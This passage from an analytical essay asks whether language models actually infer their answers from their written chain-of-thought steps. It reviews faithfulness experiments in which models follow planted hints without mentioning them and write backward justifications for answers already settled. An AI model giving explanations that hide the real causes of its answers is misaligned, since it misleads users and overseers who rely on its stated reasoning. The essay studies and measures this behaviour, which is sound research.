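The claim that dependence is sufficient for inference is easier to refute. In Plantinga's case of the coffee stain, removing my belief that I see Aline would also remove my belief about the stain. My belief about the stain would therefore pass any test for dependence on my belief that I see Aline, but I inferred it from the look of my shirt, if I inferred it at all.

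A more ordinary example is a model that copies its answer from a last line such as "so the answer is D". The answer depends entirely on the chain, but replacing all the arithmetic with nonsense would not change the answer.

This is a good objection to treating dependence on the chain as evidence of inference from the arithmetic, but it does not show that the arithmetic played no part in the answer. The model also wrote the last line, and it may have written D there because the multiplication gave 7.2%. In that case, Lewis's chain of dependences runs from the multiplication through the last line to the answer, and the model did its reasoning before the final answer, then reported the result. An experimenter can test this by altering the multiplication and letting the model write the last line afresh, as some corruption tests do. Altering the multiplication while leaving "so the answer is D"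 in place tests only whether the model copies its answer from the last line.

Tracing a chain of dependences back from an answer can lead to a step from which the answer was not inferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking allowed him to continue, but few people would say that the boulder caused him to continue. A chain of thought can have the same structure. The model writes that 24% of 30% is 72%, flags this as too large, recalculates and gets 7.2%. The mistake led to the check and the check to the right answer, but nobody would say that the model inferred 7.2% from the mistake.

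An answer can also depend on a step because changing the step disrupts the model. If someone inserts a line about the weather into the television problem, or fills a sentence with misprints, and the model switches from D to C, then by definition D depended on the absence of that change. But the original sentence may have contributed nothing except that it left the model undisturbed. Oxygen is necessary for a forest fire in a similar way, and investigators usually treat it as a background condition. A test that counts every changed answer can't separate background conditions of this kind from steps the model used to infer its answer.

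### What the right kind of causation might be

Philosophers usually respond to deviant cases by saying that the premises must cause the conclusion "in the right way". Smithies doubts that anyone can analyse that phrase, but one can still ask what conditions might be added to dependence and how many deviant cases each would exclude.

One possible addition is sensitivity to content. Lewis observed that measurement and perception involve dependence between whole families of alternatives. The reading of a working barometer depends on the air pressure in the sense that each pressure would have given its own reading. For a version of the television problem without answer options, the counterpart would look like this:

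| Share of owners with four or more, as written in the step | Answer if the model uses the step |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 24% | 7.2% |
| 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 15% |

A model that follows this pattern is doing more than reacting to a disturbance. If a misprint or a remark about the weather changed its answer, the new answer would not match the table. The coffee case does not fit the pattern either, since I would have had the same belief about my shirt if I had seen someone else and been equally startled. Researchers test for this pattern when they predict a particular new answer.

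Copying meets this requirement because a copied letter always matches the one in the last line, but it depends on that line alone. If the experimenter varies the percentages and the model writes the rest of the chain itself, an answer that still agrees with the table must have come from the percentages in some way.

A second addition to the criterion is generality. A model could match four rows of a table because those four sums were in its training data. If it also handles new percentages, other invented peoples and a problem about bicycles, memory becomes a much less likely explanation. Generality does not require correct reasoning. Someone who always adds percentages that should be multiplied is just as systematic, and it is natural to say that he is reasoning, but badly. However, generality describes what a model tends to do over many problems, so a model that can multiply in general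 may still have recalled a particular answer.

Even together, sensitivity and generality do not exclude every deviant case. Suppose a friend reads my notes over my shoulder and, whenever I have written down two premises, whispers the conclusion that follows from them. I believe whatever she whispers. My conclusions now vary with my premises exactly as they should, on every subject, but she inferred them from those premises and I did not. The tool that Somov and colleagues gave their models likewise took the step from premises to conclusion for them. So the process that connects premises to conclusion must also belong to the thinker, and a test of inputs and outputs alone cannot establish that it does.

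The taking condition does not settle what distinguishes inference from mere dependence. It excludes the case where I merely believe my friend, because there I do not take my premises to support the conclusion. But Boghossian says in a note that the problem of deviant causal chains remains, because the taking must itself cause the conclusion in the right way. The condition therefore adds a requirement without explaining what "in the right way" means.

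An experiment may be able to test for something weaker, which McHugh and Way call treating the premises as support. It would leave both premises as they are and change only whether they support the conclusion. In the television problem, one could add that the 24% is a share of all Huhulians rather than of those who own a television. The figures 30% and 24% remain, but multiplying them is now a mistake, and the answer should be 24%. A model that stops multiplying is responding, in some sense, to what the numbers support, while one that continues is responding to the numbers themselves. A positive result would not satisfy Boghossian, but it would rule out many cases of mere association.

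### When the chain fully determines the answer

One might try to avoid all these difficulties by setting a higher standard than dependence, under which the answer must come from the chain and nothing else. In the diagram of question, steps and answer, this removes the long arrow from question to answer. Once the steps S are fixed, the question Q makes no further difference:

```
P(answer | Q, S) = P(answer | S)
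```

One critic reads the faithfulness experiments as tests of counterfactual dependence, and argues that a chain can accurately describe the model's reasoning without it, because the chain can report reasoning the model has already done internally. The critic also argues that an answer can depend on a chain that misdescribes the reasoning, because the answer can come entirely from a code hidden in the text.

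The same critic questions whether this property is desirable in a model. Suppose a machine takes control of your voice, makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then returns control before you name the main language of Paris. If you answer "French", you contradict what you just said, and the experimenter records your explanation as unfaithful. You would pass the test by answering "Italian", which you know is false. People also leave many influences out of their explanations, often unknowingly, but we do not usually dismiss everything they say about their reasons.

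This is convincing as a point about faithfulness, though less fair to Lanham and colleagues, who treated no single test as conclusive. It applies only partly to inference. The example of the hidden code carries over, since an answer that comes from a code is not inferred from the stated premises. The example of the accurate report does not, because the lack of dependence there gives the right result for someone who asks whether the model inferred the answer *from those steps*.

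Someone can infer a conclusion from a premise even if the premise does not fully determine how confident she is. For example, a person who concludes from last night's rain that the streets are wet may also hear tyres on wet tarmac. The sound adds to her confidence, so her memory of the rain does not fully determine it, but that memory can still be part of her basis for the conclusion.

### Where the model has no other route

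A defender of the tests can accept that dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient and still regard it as good evidence. All the counterexamples to necessity involve a second route to the same result, such as another match, another rock or a device in the brain. Without a second route, the answer depends on any step that produced it, so the tests measure the causal relation that the causal condition requires.

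This defence affects positive and negative results differently. If removing a step changes the answer, no backup could replace that step, at least under the test conditions. On Lewis's account, dependence between the two events is sufficient for causation, so the remaining task is to rule out alternatives to inference, such as copying or confusion. If removing the step leaves the answer unchanged, another route to that answer exists, but the experimenter cannot tell from this result whether that route produced the original answer or was merely available.

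Before testing any steps, one can check whether the model has a backup for a given question, meaning a way to reach the answer without the stated steps. The simplest check is to ask for the answer many times without a chain. Few of the algebra problems used by Lanham and colleagues could have had a reliable backup by this check, since without a chain the model did only a little better than guessing. Nearly all of their easiest science questions had one. Replacing the chain with filler of the same length is a stricter check, because some models can use meaningless tokens to work on a problem.

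Experimenters can also design problems so that a backup is unlikely. If a premise appears only in the chain, the model cannot look it up in the question. If a problem needs more successive operations than the network's layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results or find a shortcut. Neither precaution rules out backups inside the chain, where a later line may repeat an earlier result. To rule those out, the experimenter also has to remove the repetitions or ask for the answer before the model can write the result again.

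A model that can't answer without writing out its steps may still have another way to reach the answer once it has written some of them. For example, after setting up an equation, it may be able to solve the rest internally, although it could not have done so from the question alone. Researchers therefore have to check for such alternatives at the step under test, with everything before it left in. Even then, the check is most useful on problems that the model can only just solve. A skilled reasoner usually has several ways of reaching an answer, and the more it has, the less an unchanged answer reveals about which one it used.

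## What partial dependence means

Few of the tests described so far gave scores near zero or 100%. If a model keeps its answer on 70% of questions after an experimenter removes its steps, its dependence score is 30%. The model may need the steps for some questions and not for others, or it may use them a little every time. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters for deciding whether the model inferred a particular answer.

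### One score, four situations

Suppose an experimenter measures the probability of a model's original answer on ten questions, first with the steps and then without them. These invented figures give the same average fall in two quite different cases:

| | Questions 1 to 3 | Questions 4 to 10 | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some answers depend wholly on the steps | From 1.0 to 0 | Stays at 1.0 | 0.3 |
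| Every answer depends on them a little | From 1.0 to 0.7 | From 1.0 to 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the experimenter samples one answer per question without the steps, about three of the ten answers will change in either case. Sampling many answers to each question would tell the cases apart. Recording only the most probable answer would also work, because that answer changes on three questions in the first case and on none in the second.

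A score of 0.3 can also come from a single chain of ten steps, if removing any one of three steps changes the answer and removing any one of the other seven leaves it the same. Or the answer may depend on both the steps and another cause, such as a hint in the question, so that removing the steps makes the answer less likely but still possible.

When some answers depend wholly on the steps and others not at all, the average doesn't show whether a particular answer depends on them, so one has to test that question itself. When only a few steps matter, the useful result is a list of the steps the model used. Results are harder to interpret when every answer shifts slightly, or when the stated steps and other computation both contribute to an answer, because the model may be inferring the answer only partly from its steps.

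If removing the stated steps lowers the rate at which a model gives the same answer from 1.0 to 0.7, the 0.7 measures how often the model reaches that answer some other way. The drop does not show that the steps contributed 30%, because the model may still have taken the answer from its steps in every one of the original runs.

Real scores do depend on which questions go into the average. Some researchers score only the questions that a model answered correctly, and Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the effect of that choice. They gave a model called GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic problems in which each operation feeds into later ones, edited part of the calculation, and checked whether the answer changed as it should. The score was 7.4 percentage points higher on the correctly answered problems than on all of them.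 The gap follows from a simple identity:

```
gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)
```

Let A be 1 if the model follows the edit, meaning its answer changes as it should, and 0 if it doesn't. Let C be 1 if the original answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly, and follows the edit on 60 of those 80 and on 5 of the other 20. It then follows 65% of edits overall and 75% on the problems it answered correctly. The covariance of A and C is 0.60 − 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.08, and dividing by 0.80 gives the 10-point gap. For GLM-5.3, differences between problems with more and fewer operations account for 42.8% of its gap, and Pan and Pan do not explain the rest.

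Leaving out wrong answers can also remove the most interesting cases. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analysed human annotations in which 69% of the unfaithfulness occurred on incorrect answers.

### Dividing an effect between question and steps

Causal mediation analysis is a method for studying causes that act partly through something else. Applied to a chain of thought, it divides the effect of changing the question on the answer into a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through the steps. Let P(q, s) be the probability of a given answer when the model sees question q and steps s. The model writes steps s0 for the original question q0 and steps s1 for the changed question q1.

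```
total effect    = P(q1, s1) − P(q0, s0)
direct effect   = P(q1, s0) − P(q0, s0)
indirect effect = P(q0, s1) − P(q0, s0)
```

Suppose the change is to add "A professor thinks the answer is C" to the television problem. The table gives invented probabilities of C:

| | Steps written without the hint | Steps written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint in the question | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Hint in the question | 0.25 | 0.85 |

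The total effect is 0.80, the direct effect 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.40. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.60 because some of the effect appears only when the hint and the altered steps are present together. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) shows that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Removing the hint while keeping the hinted steps lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.45, so the reverse direct effect is −0.40 and the total is 0.40 − (−0.40) = 0.80. The share of the hint's effect that went through the steps can defensibly be put at half, if we count only the indirect effect, or at three-quarters, if we count everything except the direct effect.

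Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied this method to twelve models, measuring accuracy instead of probability. One of their questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. In the changed question, Neptune replaces Vulcan, and the steps written for it conclude that Poseidon and Neptune have similar roles. If a model receives those steps with the original question and follows them, it wrongly answers yes. This fall in accuracy is the indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, the experimenters keep the original steps and change the question. The table gives both effects in percentage points for the two largest models, using steps each model wrote itself.

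| Task | ChatGPT: indirect, direct | GPT-4: indirect, direct |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 15.3, 9.1 | 40.0, 22.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.3, 1.0 | 21.0, 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1, 27.4 | 29.1, 48.0 |

GPT-4 followed the swapped steps more than ChatGPT on two tasks and much less on maths. Paul and colleagues noticed that on maths problems GPT-4 treated the swapped steps as incorrect and went on to write correct ones, which partly explains its low score there. The indirect effect also depended on which model wrote the steps. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's fell from 15.3 to 2.6 when GPT-4 had written them.

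A model's accuracy can't fall by more than its starting value. This limit weakens Paul and colleagues' finding that the indirect effect shrinks as maths problems need more steps. For Llama 3 70B, the effect fell from 66.9 points on two-step problems to zero on seven-step ones. They infer that models are less faithful on longer problems, but if a model gets few long problems right to begin with, its accuracy on them can't fall much.

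The method also creates a conflict between the question and the steps, so it shows which one the model follows in that case. In an ordinary run, the two agree, and the model may use both.

### Which arrows exist

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the answer depends causally on the steps, the instructions or both. They ran two Llama 2 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six tasks each. To test the effect of the steps, they kept the instructions fixed and either put random digits or negated statements into the steps or supplied a correct solution where they had one. To test the effect of the instructions, they kept the steps fixed and either reworded the instructions or added a remark recommending a wrong answer.

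| Structure | What affects the answer | Cases out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | The steps only | 4 |
| Common cause | The instructions only | 5 |
| Full connection | Both | 10 |
| Isolation | Neither | 5 |

On school maths, GPT-3.5 showed the causal chain. Random digits in the steps cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the misleading remark had practically no effect. On addition, it showed the common cause. Random digits barely changed its accuracy, but the remark lowered it from 78.2% to 22.8% even though the steps stayed the same. About 65% of its incorrect chains on this task led to a correct answer. Bao and colleagues say that in such cases the model is explaining an answer instead of reasoning towards it, and they call full connection a mixture of the two.

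That word doesn't specify whether the model mixes reasoning and explaining within each answer or reasons on some questions and explains on others. The boundaries between the structures are also somewhat arbitrary, because Bao and colleagues draw an arrow only if the effect is statistically significant. On a logic task with 204 questions, the misleading remark lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points, which was not significant, so they classed the case as a causal chain. On another task, with 600 questions, a drop of 1.7 points was significant. They also varied only the instructions around the question, not the problem itself, so even what they call a causal chain doesn't rule out that the figures in the question affect the answer directly.

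### Hints as a second cause

Hints are useful for studying answers that depend only partly on the stated steps, because the experimenter controls the other cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the letter that the pattern favoured. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

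The second cause can arise without researchers planting it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes argued for the same answer, "yes" or "no", both times. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute these contradictions to biases that the chains never mention.

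Barez and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation must disclose all the critical causes of the answer, though not every internal computation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a short text can't include everything that influenced a network, and that omitting a cause makes an explanation incomplete but not unfaithful. They gave small Llama and Gemma models three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention it. But replacing those chains with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one.

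Mediation analysis gave a similar result. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every small model and task, so some of the hint's influence passed through chains that did not mention it. This agrees with the experiment in which Macar and colleagues transplanted chains to a prompt without the hint. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which states the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares.

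Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the chains are not purely post-hoc, but their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because a chain written to justify C will also make C more likely when a model reads it. Barez and colleagues describe such a chain from another study, in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. Those steps could well have an indirect effect, even though the hint had already determined their conclusion.

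Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains per question and measured how often at least one of k chains mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint, Gemma's figure was close to 90% at k = 16. They argue that this growth fits incomplete reporting better than faithfulness that occurs at random, but a model that mentions the hint at random in 13% of its chains would also reach about 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶). The difference between hints is more informative, since repeated sampling hardly raised the figure for the small models when the hint was metadata or black squares. This comparison still relies on another model to detect mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real.

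Cases where a model doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer are less troubling for the narrower question of inference than for faithfulness. The stated steps can still contribute to the answer, though they aren't its whole basis. Barez and colleagues reply to Zaman and Srivastava that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains dangerous. That is a reasonable concern for someone who relies on the explanation, but it doesn't affect whether the stated steps contributed to the answer.

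### Why studies disagree about model size

Lanham and colleagues found that, above a certain size, larger models usually depended less on their stated steps. A similar decline in Llama 2 remained after Bentham and colleagues corrected for letter bias. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues predicted the final answer from a model's activations at the start of the chain more accurately in larger DeepSeek-R1 models than in smaller ones.

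Other results point the opposite way. Paul and colleagues report a larger indirect effect at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion, although they compare Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3. The effect rose only from 24.5 to 26.6 points on StrategyQA, but from 27.5 to 57.2 on school maths. In the patching experiment by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, the larger of two Qwen3 models followed its steps more often. Bao and colleagues found no steady progress towards the causal chain as model size increased.

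A separate measure of faithfulness is whether a model mentions a hint. Across twelve models, *Lie to Me* (2026) found almost no linear relation between model size and faithfulness on this measure (R² = 0.07).

The studies may disagree about how dependence varies with model size because they choose questions differently. When every model gets the same questions, larger models find them easier and can more often answer without the stated steps. This advantage disappears if the questions are too hard for any of the models to answer without steps. If this explanation is right, dependence is affected more by how hard the questions are for a given model than by the model's size.

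Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested dependence on a task of the second kind. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model tracks them through 2 to 24 swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a valid but incorrect one and let the model continue. A run counted as following the edit only if the rest of the chain and the answer were exactly what the incorrect arrangement implied. Among Qwen3 models, the share of runs that followed the edit rose from 16–18% at 0.6 billion parameters to 97–100% at 14 billion. Without written steps, every capable model performed at chance on problems with four or more swaps.

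These results fit the explanation, but part of the rise comes from greater accuracy, since a model must carry out the remaining swaps correctly to follow an edit. The post-trained 0.6-billion-parameter model followed 18% of edits and returned to the true arrangement in 3% of runs. In the other runs, it mostly made other mistakes or gave no readable answer, so it was usually losing track of the boxes rather than working independently of its steps. Across all 25 models, the rate of following edits correlated with the accuracy of the steps before the edit (r = 0.99).

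Xin therefore looked separately at problems where the model's unedited steps had been correct up to the point of the edit. Larger models still followed more edits, and Xin concludes that small models depend less on their steps even when they get them right. That doesn't follow, because the check covers only the swaps before the edit, and the model can still fail on the swaps after it.

The two-swap problems are a better test of the explanation. The largest post-trained Qwen3 model answered 58% of them correctly without any steps, so it often had a backup, and Xin expects dependence eventually to fall in such cases. Yet having a backup evidently didn't make the model resist false steps. It followed 99.6% of edits across all 1,800 problems, so even if every exception was among the 300 two-swap problems, it followed at least 97% of the edits there.

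How hard a question is for a model thus explains why larger models often don't need their steps, but it explains less well whether they follow false ones. That also depends on whether they check what they have written, and Xin had switched off Qwen3's thinking mode. The evidence on difficulty also has gaps. Harder sums did not change which of the three Llama 2 sizes depended most on its steps, and Boppana and colleagues left the harder GPQA-Diamond questions out of their comparison because the smaller models could not handle them.

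### Degrees of responsibility

A low score can also mean that several steps were each enough for the answer. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extended Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation to cover such cases. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, each voter is less responsible for the victory than each of the winner's voters would be after a 6–5 result. The degree of responsibility depends on k, the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause in question:

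```
degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)
```

After a 6–5 result, each winning vote is already decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1. After an 11–0 result, five other voters must switch sides before one vote is decisive, so the degree is 1/6. If a chain contains three calculations that each establish 7.2%, and the model uses all three, an experimenter must remove two before the answer depends on the third. Each calculation therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Deleting only one at a time would give all three a score of zero.

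*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation, relates responsibility to a cause's "degree of necessity". This describes the figures better than calling them shares of the work, because the six winning voters in the close election each have a responsibility of 1, which adds up to 6. The figures also depend on how the model reached its answer. If it read only the last calculation and the other two were available as backups, a description that includes this detail gives the last one full responsibility and the others none.

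Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what someone knows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates this with marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. He is fully responsible for the death, and the others are not responsible. But if ten marksmen are equally likely to have the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 0.1. A small number attached to a step can likewise mean either that the step was one of many redundant causes or that it had a small chance of being the only cause.

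### Inferring an answer partly from the steps

On one view of partial dependence, suggested by the marksmen example, the model either inferred its answer from the steps or didn't, and only the evidence comes in degrees. This view fits a model that needs its steps for three questions in ten, but a score of 30% isn't a 30% probability that the model inferred its answer from the steps. The test can miss an inference if the model has a backup way to reach the same answer. Copying or confusion can also make the answer depend on the steps without any inference.

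Another view is that inference itself comes in degrees, since people rest a belief more heavily on one reason than on another. But it is hard to say what the degree measures. When two calculations are each enough for the answer, deleting one gives a score of zero and the formula for responsibility gives one half, yet the model may have used both completely. In the example with the professor's hint, mediation analysis gives either one half or three-quarters.

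An inference can seem partial when only its conclusion is a matter of degree. If a forecaster's reasons raise her confidence in an event from 60% to 90%, she has concluded that the event is 90% likely, and that conclusion depends entirely on her reasons. A model's probability for an answer may represent this kind of confidence, or it may only describe how often the model picks that answer.

A third view is that a model infers an answer from premises if it reaches the answer partly because of them. Suppose a juror votes to convict partly because of the fingerprints and partly because she dislikes the defendant. We would naturally say that she inferred his guilt from the fingerprints, even though her dislike contributed to her vote. By the same standard, a model that arrives at C through its steps and a hint has inferred C partly from its steps.

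Wright's proposal is stricter because it requires the listed premises to explain the move to the conclusion completely. Adding a premise can sometimes meet that requirement. For example, a professor's opinion is evidence, so the model may have inferred C from its steps together with that opinion. But a habit of answering "yes" and the juror's dislike aren't premises, so they can't be added. Wright's standard would therefore deny that the juror inferred guilt from the fingerprints at all, which seems too strict for people and so too strict for models.

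Even if a conclusion need only rest partly on the stated reasons, rationalisation must still be excluded. If the juror had decided to convict out of dislike and mentioned the fingerprints only to justify the verdict, the fingerprints would have contributed nothing to her conclusion. The juror with mixed motives differs in that the fingerprints contributed something, and how much is secondary. For a model, a small effect that an experimenter can trace from the content of a step to the answer is therefore better evidence of inference than a large effect that might come from confusion.

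## Whether steps that change nothing can still be reasoning

If the steps in a chain of thought played no part in producing or sustaining the answer, the model did not reach the answer by reasoning through them. The steps are a rationalisation, even if each one is sound. The same objection applies to a juror who convicts out of dislike and cites the fingerprints only to justify her verdict.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies this thought to language models in general. It compares them to a student who gives the right answer while ignoring the teacher's explanation, and so does not know the answer. Its evidence is that models sometimes succeed despite a faulty explanation, and sometimes diagnose a problem correctly but fail to fix it. A model that succeeds despite a false explanation did not succeed because of it. But these cases don't show that the link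 between explanation and action is missing when both are right, so the claim that models "systematically" lack it goes too far.

### Holding a belief for a reason

Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation. It distinguishes the reasons a belief rests on from good reasons that the person merely has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes four kinds of theory:

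| Theory | A belief rests on a reason if |
|---|---|
| Causal | The reason produces the belief, or keeps it in place, in the right way |
| Counterfactual | The reason causes the belief, or would have done so if the actual cause had been missing |
| Doxastic (from the Greek for "belief") | The person believes that the reason is good evidence for it |
| Causal-doxastic | The reason causes the belief, or the person recognises the reason as a good one in a suitable way |

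Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, calls basing a belief on a reason the minimal core of inference, and Smithies treats inference as one kind of basing. Which steps can count as reasoning without changing the answer therefore depends partly on the theory of basing. On a causal theory, a step that didn't produce the answer may still have sustained it. Non-causal theories allow a belief to be based on a reason that had no effect on it.

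### Checks that pass

Suppose a model works out that 7.2% of Huhulians have four or more televisions, then checks the result by counting 72 such people in every 1,000. The check passes and the model answers D. Deleting the check would not change the answer, but if the count had come to 60, the model might have gone back and found a mistake.

A check can be useful even if it usually changes nothing. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves, for a simplified task, that unreliable checks still improve accuracy if their error rates stay within certain bounds. Suppose, for example, that a model gets 80 of 100 steps right, and its check passes 72 of the right steps and 8 of the wrong ones. Then 90% of the steps that pass are right. If the model redoes each rejected step until an attempt passes, its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, although the check leaves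 the first attempt unchanged four times out of five.

Human inference may often work this way. Boghossian describes Mark Richard's view that a conclusion usually comes to mind automatically, and the thinker can then accept it, reject a premise or check whether it follows. When a light won't go on, someone may think at once that she pulled a wire loose while changing the bulb. She can then keep or drop that belief, and a check that finds no problem is part of how she decides.

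This defence works only if the check could have failed, because a step that would approve any answer isn't checking it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked for such steps in eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to find every line that stated a possible answer, then examined the text between each of these lines and the next. Over 90% of these passages left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

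The 90% figure does not show that the checks were empty, because most first answers were right and a good check should pass a right answer. What happened to the wrong answers matters more. The table's last column divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong. This is a net figure, because some right answers also became wrong.

| Model and problems | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers corrected (net) |
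|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral Small, average of all five sets | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| Magistral Small, AIME 2024 | 83.8% | 84.2% | 2% |
| Magistral Small, Math500 | 94.0% | 97.0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, average of all five sets | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Math500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |

So these models can overturn a wrong answer, but they rarely do on AIME, the harder competition. The figures for Math500 are probably too high, because human readers accepted only 94% of the answers the marking model picked out. When only about 5% of first answers are wrong, a few lines wrongly marked as answers could produce many apparent corrections.

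Checks on single steps also have some effect. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that when a check explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected versions led to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals. Many of the "corrected" steps had apparently been right already, but the corrections helped on balance.

Other passages only look like checks. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes reflections that affirm what the model has just written, some of which only repeat the conclusion. A repetition contains no second calculation that could give a different result.

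An experimenter can test whether a check is real by putting an error into the original calculation, having the model write a new check, and comparing the result with the one for the correct calculation. If the model overturns wrong results much more often than right ones, its check is sensitive to mistakes. Leaving the original check in place is less informative because it shows only whether the model uses a check that is already written.

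A positive result would be enough to count the check as reasoning, since it would show that the check controls whether the model keeps its answer. Even then, the model got D from the multiplication before the check gave it a reason to keep that answer.

### Reasons that take over from other reasons

People sometimes prove what they already believe. A mathematician may believe a conjecture because she has worked through a hundred cases, and prove it a year later. The proof did not give her the belief, but if she then found errors in half the cases, she would still believe the conjecture because of the proof. Boghossian counts a change in the basis of a belief as inference, along with gaining or losing a belief.

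Causal theories can allow for this because a cause can sustain an effect that something else began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a sustaining reason to a rope that holds a hanging plant at its height. Paul Moser's theory requires this kind of support and some awareness, which need not be in words, that the reason supports the belief. Conversely, most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia have forgotten how they learned it, so whatever produced the belief no longer sustains it.

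A model gives its answer in a few tokens and does not hold it over months, so it is less obvious what the steps could sustain. But a model may lean towards D early in the chain, and that leaning has to last until the final answer. Later steps might maintain it. If a user then objects to the answer, the steps may also help the model stand by D, unless the developer has deleted the chain from its context.

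An experimenter could test this by putting pressure on the answer, with and without the steps. The probabilities of D here are invented:

| | No objection | User insists that the answer is C |
|---|---|---|
| Steps kept | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Steps replaced by filler | 0.97 | 0.40 |

An ordinary test uses only the first column, where the steps make a difference of one percentage point, compared with 50 points under pressure.

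This shows that the steps can sustain the answer, but not that they were doing so before the objection. Similarly, a slack rope tied to a plant on a shelf would hold the plant if the shelf broke, but until then the shelf carries all the weight. To show that the steps were already sustaining the answer, one would need evidence from inside the network that it used them as it answered in the undisturbed run.

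Kevin McCain's version of the causal theory combines the two requirements. On his account, a belief is based on a set of reasons if each reason actually and directly causes it, and if the reasons together would be enough to sustain it with every other direct cause switched off. Applying this to a model requires evidence that it used the steps in the original run, and a test of whether it still answers D from them when its other routes to that answer are blocked.

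The word "directly" in McCain's theory means that if Sally infers *q* from *p*, and then *t* from *q*, *p* is not a basis for her belief in *t*. By the same standard, a model's answer might be based on the last line of a chain but not on the calculation leading to it. McCain replies that Sally's belief in *t* still depends on her belief in *p*. That is enough if the question is whether the calculation contributed, but it is strange to say that a proof's conclusion depends on its premises without being based on them.

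### Steps that report an inference already made

Smithies describes someone who goes to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain, and wakes up knowing that the friend will cancel their bike ride. If asked how she knows, she can say that rain is forecast and that the friend always cancels when it rains. Saying this doesn't change her belief. But if Smithies is right that she reached the belief by unconscious inference, she inferred it from those same premises.

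A chain of thought could have no effect on the answer for the same reason. The model might multiply 24% by 30% internally, and that calculation might produce both the written steps and the answer. Deleting the steps would not change the answer, because the model would already have made the inference.

But the steps would look the same if the model had first settled on D, by whatever means, and then written something to justify it. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by intervening inside the network:

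| What the experimenter changes | If the steps report an inference | If the steps justify a settled answer |
|---|---|---|
| The product, 7.2%, inside the network | Steps and answer both change to match | The answer stays at D, and the steps still support it |
| Only the leaning towards D, inside the network | The steps still give 7.2%, which no longer fits the answer | The steps change to support the new answer |
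| The written steps | The answer stays at D | The answer stays at D |

The ordinary test, in the third row, can't distinguish them. Cox and colleagues came close to running the test in the second row when they steered models towards a wrong answer. The chains with invented premises look like justifications, while those with true premises but a conclusion that doesn't follow look more like reports. But the steering also acted on the final answer, and they did not try to change an intermediate result.

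Timing is only weak evidence that the text describes changes that have already happened in the model. Boppana and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-R1's chains on MMLU, reconsiderations of an answer appeared twice as often just after a shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. That order fits this explanation, but in GPT-OSS the reconsiderations tended to come before the shift.

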